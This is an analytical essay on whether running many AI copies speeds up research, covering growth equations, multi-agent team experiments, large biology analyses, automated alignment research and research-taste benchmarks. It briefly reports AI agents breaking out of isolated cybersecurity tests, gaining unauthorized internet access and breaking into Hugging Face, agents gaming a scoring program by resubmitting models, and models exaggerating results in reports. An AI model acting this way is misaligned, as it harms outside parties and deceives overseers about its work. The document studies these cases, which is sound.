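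If the cause is a shortage of reading time, AI instances should suffer much less from it. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 at launch. At that price, an instance could read 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each for $1,250. But it could hold only a small fraction of them in working memory at once, so it would still have to choose which ones to build on. Models that learned from human literature may well favour the same famous papers as human researchers, and a million copies of a model would probably share that preference.

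The size of each team may matter as well as the size of the field. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Small teams scored higher on the disruption index, which is based on whether later authors cite a work without citing its sources. They also drew on older and less popular ideas, while large teams built on recent, popular work and attracted attention sooner. Most of the difference remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it does not arise only because more original people prefer small teams.

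The index has the weaknesses that Larrègue and Gingras described. It may also penalize papers with long reference lists, since later authors have more chances to cite one of those references. Even if the finding is right, it is less discouraging for AI than it may appear, because a company could organize a million instances as 300,000 small teams as easily as one enormous one. It would also need large teams to develop the new ideas. Human teams may also become cautious for reasons that matter less to AI instances, such as protecting everyone's career.

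### Thinking faster

Extra minds cannot do the second step of an argument before someone has finished the first. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle many squares depend on other unsolved squares, so most of the people would have to wait. The paper criticizes AI researchers for often reporting computing power as a single number, as if parallel and sequential calculations were equivalent.

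More minds can still help if there are many possible next steps. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps in order, and at each step there are ten promising ideas, only one of which works. Each idea takes an hour to check. One mind needs 5.5 attempts per step on average, or 5,500 hours in all. Ten minds can check all ten ideas at once and finish in 1,000 hours, but a hundred minds would take just as long as ten. One mind running ten times faster would need 550 hours, and further speedups would keep reducing that time.

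A company can run fewer instances of a model to make each one faster, because a chip that serves fewer instances at once usually generates each one's text more quickly. This works only up to a point, after which more speed requires faster hardware or a model that needs less computation to run.

Either number or speed could feed back into itself. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but the equations in Solomonoff's essay describe growing numbers. Let c be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with the original human community counted as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and s the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

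dc/dt = s x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

The constant k is 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community does not grow. As the community grows, the price of computing falls faster, so each dollar buys more researchers, who lower the price further. If s is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years. Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that the equations must break down, but he still thought hundredfold growth very likely within the eleven years.

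He assumes in his equations that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate, which means a λ of 1 and a β of 0. The 18-fold rise in research behind Moore's law contradicts this. A β/λ of 0.2 would by itself only delay the explosion, but Trammell's ceiling could prevent it.

In the speed version, nobody has to divide the work, so the ceiling on numbers does not apply. If the first round takes two years and speed doubles after each round, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Ord explains that the speed need not double each time, as the robotics researcher Hans Moravec noticed. If successive generations run at 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on times the original speed, infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If they run at 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on times the original speed, progress still accelerates, but the total time grows without limit.

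Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that if it can never fall below some minimum, capability stays finite at any given time, however much each round improves the machines. It can still grow extremely fast. Suppose the first round takes two years, including three months of manufacturing. Design work takes half as long in each round as in the last, but manufacturing does not speed up. After four years, the machines have doubled their speed only three times, instead of infinitely many times as they would if manufacturing sped up too. After about five years, they spend about nine-tenths of their time waiting for new chips, and each doubling takes little more than three months. After ten years, they have doubled their speed 26 times, making them about 67 million times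 as fast as at the start.

This depends heavily on how long manufacturing takes. If it takes one year of the first two-year round, there are only eight doublings in ten years, a 256-fold increase, compared with 32-fold if every round took two years. New chip factories usually take longer than a year to build, although not every improvement needs one. Limits on signal speed, heat and available energy would probably end the doublings long before the 26th.

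Better software could shorten the rounds without new chips, since AI systems might find ways to train their successors faster. Ord expects the length of a round to reach a minimum here too, because each new model still needs some training. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience a three-month training run as 250 years, so making the mind even faster would help little unless it had other work to do while it waited.

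## What teams of AI researchers have achieved

Companies can already run far more AI instances than they employ researchers, so some claims about the effect of having more researchers can be tested. Most of these experiments use agents, which are instances that can use tools such as a search engine or a code editor and take many steps without a person approving each one. The results depend heavily on what the team is compared with. A team of ten agents can easily beat one agent that works for an hour but still lose to one agent that gets the whole team's computing power.

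### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the stricter comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The group, mostly at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working either alone or in a team of up to four agents. A single agent could take more steps than each team member, so both sides had about the same total budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The other kinds had a coordinating agent that handed out the work and combined the results, discussion among the agents, or both.

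The table gives a single agent's success rate on each set of tasks and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of team scored, as a proportion of that rate.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
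| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks divided well. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at business operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. An agent working alone searched the sources one at a time and covered too little. Crafting in Minecraft is a short chain of steps, and dividing it only created extra work. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

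Because they had to coordinate, teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. A single agent has everything it has learned in one working memory, while team members have to compress what they know into messages, which leave things out and take up space in the readers' memories. Yet teams whose agents never communicated were the worst teams in five of the six sets of tasks. The program combined these teams' work unusually poorly, since it neither took a vote nor picked the best answer.

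Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results fit this rule only loosely. The best teams slightly improved on a 63% success rate in office work, and gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Whether a task divides seems to matter more than how hard it is. (The small gaps in the two programming rows mean little, because each model attempted only 20 tasks in each.)

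Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, the effect of using a team was −0.3%. Because the computing budgets were equal, the study shows when it is worth dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents, which is often a bad idea if the job is sequential and speed doesn't matter. It doesn't show that extra copies are useless, since a company that doubles its number of instances normally doubles the computing power they use as well.

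*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of team size. It varies the number of agents while keeping the tasks, instructions and model settings the same, and finds that efficiency per token does not change in proportion to team size. The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book about software projects in which Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. One of his reasons was that n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Brooks also discussed a remedy, the "surgical team", in which one programmer does the central work and everyone else assists. The 2026 paper adapts this structure to agents and concludes that it can limit communication overhead as teams grow.

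### Thousands of agents on existing data

Much larger teams have worked on biological data, where a project can consist of thousands of similar, independent questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced one such project with Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI. PerturbAI had disrupted genes in mouse brains and recorded how individual cells responded. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), the resulting atlas covers 1,947 disease-associated gene disruptions and more than 7.7 million cells.

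A team of 1,946 agents running OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model analysed these results in 32 minutes. Each agent took one part of the atlas, according to *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. The agents examined how cells had responded, searched the literature for related findings and suggested mechanisms, which the system then combined. If every agent worked for the full 32 minutes, they ran for about 1,040 hours in total, which would take one agent about six weeks of continuous running.

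The researchers estimate that a person would need months to a year to do the work, based on assumptions about how long each gene disruption and each paper would take to review. No human team did the work for comparison, and people would probably have skipped many of the less promising genes.

Biologists compared the team's reports with a single agent's in 20 matched pairs, without knowing which was which. In 60 judgments, they preferred the team's interpretation 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties. Their criteria included novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

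This is decent evidence that the team wrote more convincing reports. But the experts could not tell from a report whether its explanation was true, and they may have favoured reports that drew on more literature. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. The single agent seems to have done far less work, so the comparison does not show whether one agent given six weeks would have written equally good reports. Even if it would have, the team would have saved six weeks.

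One lead shows why the results need laboratory testing. Disrupting the gene *Dctn1* raised the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, and the researchers suggested a possible link between cholesterol transport and neurodegeneration. The extra activity could contribute to disease, help cells cope with it, or be unrelated to it. Having more agents read more papers is unlikely to settle which is true.

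Other large teams have produced leads of the same kind. 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unfamiliar systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 3,500 candidates, then 20. An agent noticed that one of them sat beside a row of evenly spaced repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Other researchers had already seen related enzymes but missed the repeats. Human scientists at Anthropic then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, or whether it can edit genes. The agents used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each, which is not an enormous amount of reasoning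 per agent; the search mostly needed someone to look at every candidate.

In *The Virtual Biotech*, Stanford researchers assigned individual clinical trials to a team of about 37,000 AI agents. The resulting analysis of 55,984 trials linked drugs' progress through trials and their rates of side effects to how specific the drugs' targets are to particular cell types. The pattern comes from past trials, so it might have other causes, and the researchers present their results as hypotheses that need testing.

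When thousands of agents share an analysis, somebody also has to decide on the method. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* reports that 30 agents, ten each running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, planned a new analysis of the same published data on gene activity in bacteria. They proposed 18 different procedures, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published one. The plans still had 11 different designs if only the steps that could change the results are counted. Human analysts vary too. In a 2020 study, 70 teams analysed the same brain-imaging dataset, and no two chose the same procedure.

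This variety is useful if all the agents analyse the same data, because it shows which findings depend on the method. If each agent studies a different gene or clinical trial, the variety makes their results hard to compare. A coordinator can impose one method on all the agents, but then any mistake in the method affects every result.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents run a whole research cycle of proposing ideas, testing them and trying again. The agents worked on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Their task was to train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

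For each kind of behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method and write it up, and then train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and its code on a forum that the other four could read. The program used three to five tests for each behaviour, and worked out for each test how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

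share of the gap closed = (score − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. It also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For five agents, that is 32 agent-hours, which cost about $128 at roughly $4 each, not counting the chips used for training. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

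The comparison is unfair to the humans, because they submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from their earlier attempts. The agents' score is also partly luck, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores, and this problem gets worse with larger teams. If equally good methods receive scores with normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high with 100 methods and about 3.2 with 1,000. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

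The main experiments always used five agents, so they cannot show whether one agent would have done as well, or fifty much better. A smaller experiment tested whether the agents gained from reading each other's results. A team's best method for one behaviour closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. But a team with no internet access, which had a literature review prepared in advance, reached 29.4%. Removing internet access presumably doesn't improve research, so chance could probably produce differences of this size. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once for this comparison, and they found larger differences between repeated runs of the same version.

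Agents may set up such a forum even when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents improvised a message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information.

The alignment agents also tended to think alike, as copies do. In one experiment, some teams received five different human starting ideas, one for each agent, while others received one shared idea or none. Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' proposals into eight families of method and measured their variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight families equally and 0 if they used only one. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but this advantage disappeared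 within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly equivalent to using 1.3 families equally. Neither kind of guidance improved the results.

The agents changed methods on two of the behaviours when another did better, but they evidently passed over some methods at least as good as the ones they chose. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge rated too predictable, and the best scores matched or beat those from ordinary runs. In separate audits of how the trained models behaved in conversation, one of the two more original methods did much better than the usual one and the other did worse.

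Longer runs brought diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for a week on a larger model, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. These included some from the main experiments, such as deception, and some new ones, such as harassment. The best score was 17 out of 100 after one day and 22 at the end. With a second model, the best score reached 39 by the third day, and none of the 112 later attempts improved on it. A team ten times the size might have found something better, or might have reached the same plateau sooner.

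The agents could try so many ideas because automatic tests and AI-run audits evaluated all of this work. Much of alignment research has no such tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that without them, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. More agents would make this worse if the same few people had to check all their work. AI reviewers could help with the volume, but Torres reports a study in which different models' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six.

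### Records from inside AI companies

AI companies' own records cover real research instead of set tasks, but it is much harder to tell what caused the changes they show. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only one part of research, though, and AI systems may write more of it than people would for the same job. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is a more useful figure. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

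In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. Copies are well suited to monitoring because it has to continue all night and rarely requires a new idea.

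These figures measure how often agents finish the tasks they receive. Estimating how much faster research becomes requires several more assumptions. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, the agents' successes saved all the time those tasks would have taken, and their failures wasted no time. The remaining 54% of the work would still take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law the researcher could work at most about 1.9 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and presumably keep the tasks they think agents would fail. It could also be larger, because agents can do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for and can help with tasks they cannot finish.

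The doubling since March is probably weak evidence about the effect of running more agents. Whether an agent finishes a task without help depends mainly on how capable it is, and if one agent cannot do a task, a hundred copies of it may all fail too. Staff may also have learned which tasks to give to agents.

OpenAI's spending is better evidence of how many AI instances each researcher uses. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. At GPT-5's launch price for output, that would have paid for about 280 instances producing ten tokens a second around the clock. The actual number is probably far smaller, since newer models cost more and agents usually read much more than they write. Still, a typical researcher there seems to have had the equivalent of a sizeable team.

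The best outside evidence on the overall pace of research comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

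The first finding is an estimate from test results. The second is a weaker inference about causes, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. METR may have had good grounds for it, but outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Progress may also be faster on well-specified tasks than on vaguer ones, such as deciding what to study.

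Even if AI assistance accounts for the whole speed-up, that does not show how much of it came from running more instances. In the growth equation, a fourfold rise in research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ, the exponent for duplication of effort, is 0.5. That rise could have come from Anthropic running more instances of the models it had in 2025, from better models, or from people learning to use them. Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the period, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

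### How to isolate the effect of number

The controlled studies come closer to answering this because each kept the model the same and compared ways of working. But Kim and colleagues tested at most four agents and gave them no extra computing power, while the mouse-brain study compared one agent with 1,946, with no team sizes in between. To learn what more instances add, researchers would have to fix the model and vary only the size of the team, as in Trammell's proposed NanoGPT experiment. They could, for example, give 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instances the same problem, tools and instructions for 100 hours.

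The results would give a direct estimate of λ. According to the growth equation, if research effort stays constant, the time needed to get from one level of technology to another is proportional to 1/R^λ, where R is research effort. The other exponent, β, affects how long the journey takes but affects every team equally. So if one agent takes time T₁ to reach some score, and n agents take Tₙ to reach the same score, then

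T₁ / Tₙ = n^λ, and so λ = log(T₁ / Tₙ) / log n

Suppose one agent reaches its best score at the end of the 100 hours, and ten agents reach that score in 20 hours. The ten agents are five times as fast, so λ is about 0.7. If 100 agents take four hours, they are 25 times as fast, and λ is again about 0.7. If 1,000 agents also take four hours, the team has probably reached a ceiling like the one Trammell describes.

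A few additions would make the result much easier to interpret. A team whose members cannot communicate, scored by its best member's result, would show how much of the gain comes from many tries and how much from working together. A single agent that runs ten times as long would show whether ten agents achieve more than one with the same total computing power. Each version would need several runs, because the alignment teams' results varied widely, and a hidden test to keep the largest team from winning by luck.

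The hardest choice is how to divide the computing power for experiments. If every agent gets its own chips for training models, a thousand agents can run a thousand times as many experiments, and the test measures the effect of extra chips as well as extra agents. If the whole team shares one agent's chips, most of the agents will spend their time waiting to use them. Running the test both ways would show how much the extra agents add when the computing power stays the same.

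## Whether numbers can replace ability

Measuring λ, the exponent for duplication of effort, shows how much extra copies speed up work that one copy can already do, but not whether many copies together could do work that is too hard for any one of them. The growth equation assumes they could, because R^λ has no upper limit. Suppose the AI researcher Alec Radford advances AI a hundred times as fast as a first-year computer science student. With λ at 0.5, the equation implies that 10,000 students would match him and 40,000 would be twice as fast.

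Tadepalli calls this kind of implication implausible, and it is even less plausible for copies. A group of 10,000 real students would probably include a few exceptionally gifted ones, but 10,000 copies of an average student would include none. The copies could study for years, but then they would no longer be first-year students.

Still, a hundred students could probably run one experiment with a hundred different settings as well as Radford could, and much sooner. Research includes both kinds of work, so Tadepalli divides it into tasks.

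### Capability and efficiency

In Tadepalli's model, an AI company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute, the computing power that runs its AI systems. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work the AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. People must do the tasks the AI can't, however many copies of it are running. Research requires every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

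Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of researchers whose work the computers can do on tasks within the AI's capability, and α the capability. If the company divides the work as well as possible, its total research effort is

R = (α^(1/σ) X^(−s) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^(−s))^(−1/s), where s = (1 − σ)/σ

Here σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. The formula applies until α reaches X/(L + X). Beyond that point, research effort is L + X.

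For a company with 1,000 human researchers, the formula gives these totals, in researcher-equivalents:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Computers do the work of 9,000 | Computers do the work of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 |

If capability stays at 50%, making the AI ten times as efficient raises research effort by less than a third, because 1,000 people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Even unlimited efficiency would raise it only to about 5,900. Raising capability from 90% to 99% without improving efficiency adds nothing, because the computers are already fully occupied and only spread the same work over more tasks. Improving both, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, multiplies research effort about 22-fold.

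Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they let the same chips do the work of more researchers. Copying also adds researchers, but it can raise capability only indirectly, if the copies invent a better model.

For progress to keep accelerating without new chips or staff, each advance has to provide enough extra research effort to pay for the next, harder one. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. With β as the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, a software intelligence explosion requires both

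efficiency returns: λη / β > 1

capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

If the first condition fails, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. If the second fails, the people doing the remaining human-only tasks eventually limit overall progress. The smaller of the two returns determines the long-run outcome.

Ord regards models of growing efficiency as something like a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do every part of research, but if it can't, an explosion in efficiency alone may never start.

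### Whether the two conditions hold

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

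The estimate of capability returns is much higher, at 3.45, but takes more steps. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

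All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he doesn't treat that figure as the probability of one. He chose the ranges of inputs to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when people did most of the research. The result also depends heavily on efficiency growth. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth produced an explosion, but 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. Published estimates of that growth range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, so the 49% largely reflects disagreement about how fast efficiency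 is improving.

The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the test tasks behind the 60% figure took people more than four hours. The model also assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But an experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that an idea won't work, and this could be harder for an AI system than a full day of programming. If many short tasks are this hard for AI systems, capability could be the tighter limit after all.

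Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need, and assumes that AI never fully automates research. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as extra efficiency. Tadepalli acknowledges that quality and quantity are therefore still interchangeable within each task, so the model only reduces the problem with the first-year students.

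Earlier estimates of the returns to software research used only one condition, because they assumed that AI had automated all of AI research. In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the returns between 1 and 4. They estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, compared with nine months in Tadepalli's main estimate. A six-month doubling would give returns of about 1.6 using Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. Eth and Davidson also thought new capabilities might have contributed more to software progress than efficiency, which would raise the returns further. Tadepalli lists other central estimates of 1.9 for language models and about 1.2 for computer vision, both higher than the 0.8 for chess. Several of the ranges around these estimates include values below 1.

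### How many copies a better model is worth

Davidson expects much of the progress after AI automates AI research, and probably most of it, to come from more intelligent systems rather than from more or faster copies. But his forecasts measure research effort in parallel copies, so he needs a way to convert ability into an equivalent number of copies.

He starts with small differences, where the comparison makes sense. In his example, a team of researchers who are one standard deviation more productive gets as much done as a team three times the size, and either change speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. He then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. On this basis, a model that makes progress ten times as fast would be about 5.7 standard deviations better, and would be equivalent to roughly 510 copies of the original.

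Davidson agrees that average researchers may be unable to match such a model, no matter how many there are. The 510 copies represent how much faster progress would be. He also assumes that adding more copies always helps. He considers this extremely unrealistic for actual copies, but appropriate when most of the "copies" stand for greater ability, and he hopes the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. An explosion in a forecast like this is therefore weak evidence that copying alone could cause one.

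It is also very uncertain how many extra copies would match a given gain in ability. Davidson's main assumptions imply that ten times the effective compute for training makes research progress about four times as fast. When he instead used a survey of AI researchers on how much more their best colleagues achieve, he got about 2.2 times. The lower figure implies that doubling the number of copies would be better than doubling the effective compute used to train a better model, but he thinks this implication is probably wrong.

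### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part that concerns experiments by giving AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI programmer, always Claude Opus 4.8, implemented them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and ran one experiment at a time.

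The main measure was the chip time the best expert on a problem needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half the experts' chip time, although the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

OpenAI's older o1 model scored only 0.07, which means the experts could match its final result with about 7% of its chip time. Fourteen copies of o1, each with its own chip, probably would not have made up the difference, because older models often struggled to improve on their first working solution and just kept adjusting its settings. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

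Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in chip time has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models are quickly learning to match an expert's result with less computing, but are improving on it much more slowly.

Thinking longer may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to predict results and decide what would make it abandon an experiment. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with chip time and cost 53% more, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement. Models were also clearly weak at interpreting results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

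Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose a good problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, which asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the best models of the time on general tests of AI agents.

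The researchers' own judgments were not very reliable either. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having the researchers talk in pairs, and by keeping only confident judgments about proposals with clearly different scores. The test shows whether models share researchers' preferences, but because nobody carried out the proposals, it doesn't show whether those preferences are right.

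Even so, judging proposals is a good example of a short task that current models find difficult. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the best AI systems can complete some research tasks that take experts days. If Tadepalli's model were right, those systems could already judge proposals.

More copies may not help much with this kind of judgment. If 101 independent judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. More reasoning by a single instance raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but it was the only one of five models that improved in both versions of the test.

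The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) notes that AI companies still rely mostly on people to set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Many attempts at something new

Producing a huge number of proposals does not seem to make up for weak judgment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with research that people published later, in 2026. The models covered the problems and general methods that researchers took up, but rarely found the specific approaches. This measure penalizes a brilliant idea that nobody else has had, but proposals whose ideas matched no human paper also did worst when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which.

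Teams may not help much either. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper and proposed small follow-up experiments, working alone or in teams. On average, the teams' experiments were not measurably better.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers had recently developed a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had not been exposed to this work to find an equally good method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars of computing on experiments. Both models also exaggerated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

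The agents could do plenty of trial and error, so a lack of attempts was probably not the main problem. But this was one invention, and Epoch AI picked it because it had worked. A typical human team given the same budget might also have failed to find anything as good.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used less clearly defined problems. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' failings included poor judgment about what was worth publishing and a lack of creativity.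 A second model working with different software failed in similar ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. The failures are still informative because the agents could do the engineering. Extra copies could have run more experiments, but they would have needed a better idea of which experiments would answer the question.

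Some apparent failures of invention are weaker evidence that AI systems lack the ability. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions in their study, and it found none with an important component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs also found none. But none of the human experts' final solutions had such a component either, so these problems may not have needed inventions. AI systems have also found original results elsewhere. Baig and colleagues cite an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a subject in which others can check a proposed answer.

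### Why cheap checking matters

Extra attempts have been most useful when a program could quickly check whether they had succeeded. Models solved many more programming problems with repeated attempts when tests could identify the correct code. Anthropic's alignment agents beat the proposals of 28 human researchers when they could score each method automatically and try again. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents trying to improve a result also got fast feedback. Some models did far better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. Fast feedback can evidently produce steady improvement without major new ideas, and it doesn't remove differences in ability.

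Jaffe and Sherburn removed the feedback from four of their problems, so the models no longer saw their scores or knew exactly how the scoring worked. Efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts could still see their scores. Both models usually made their own tests instead, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly.

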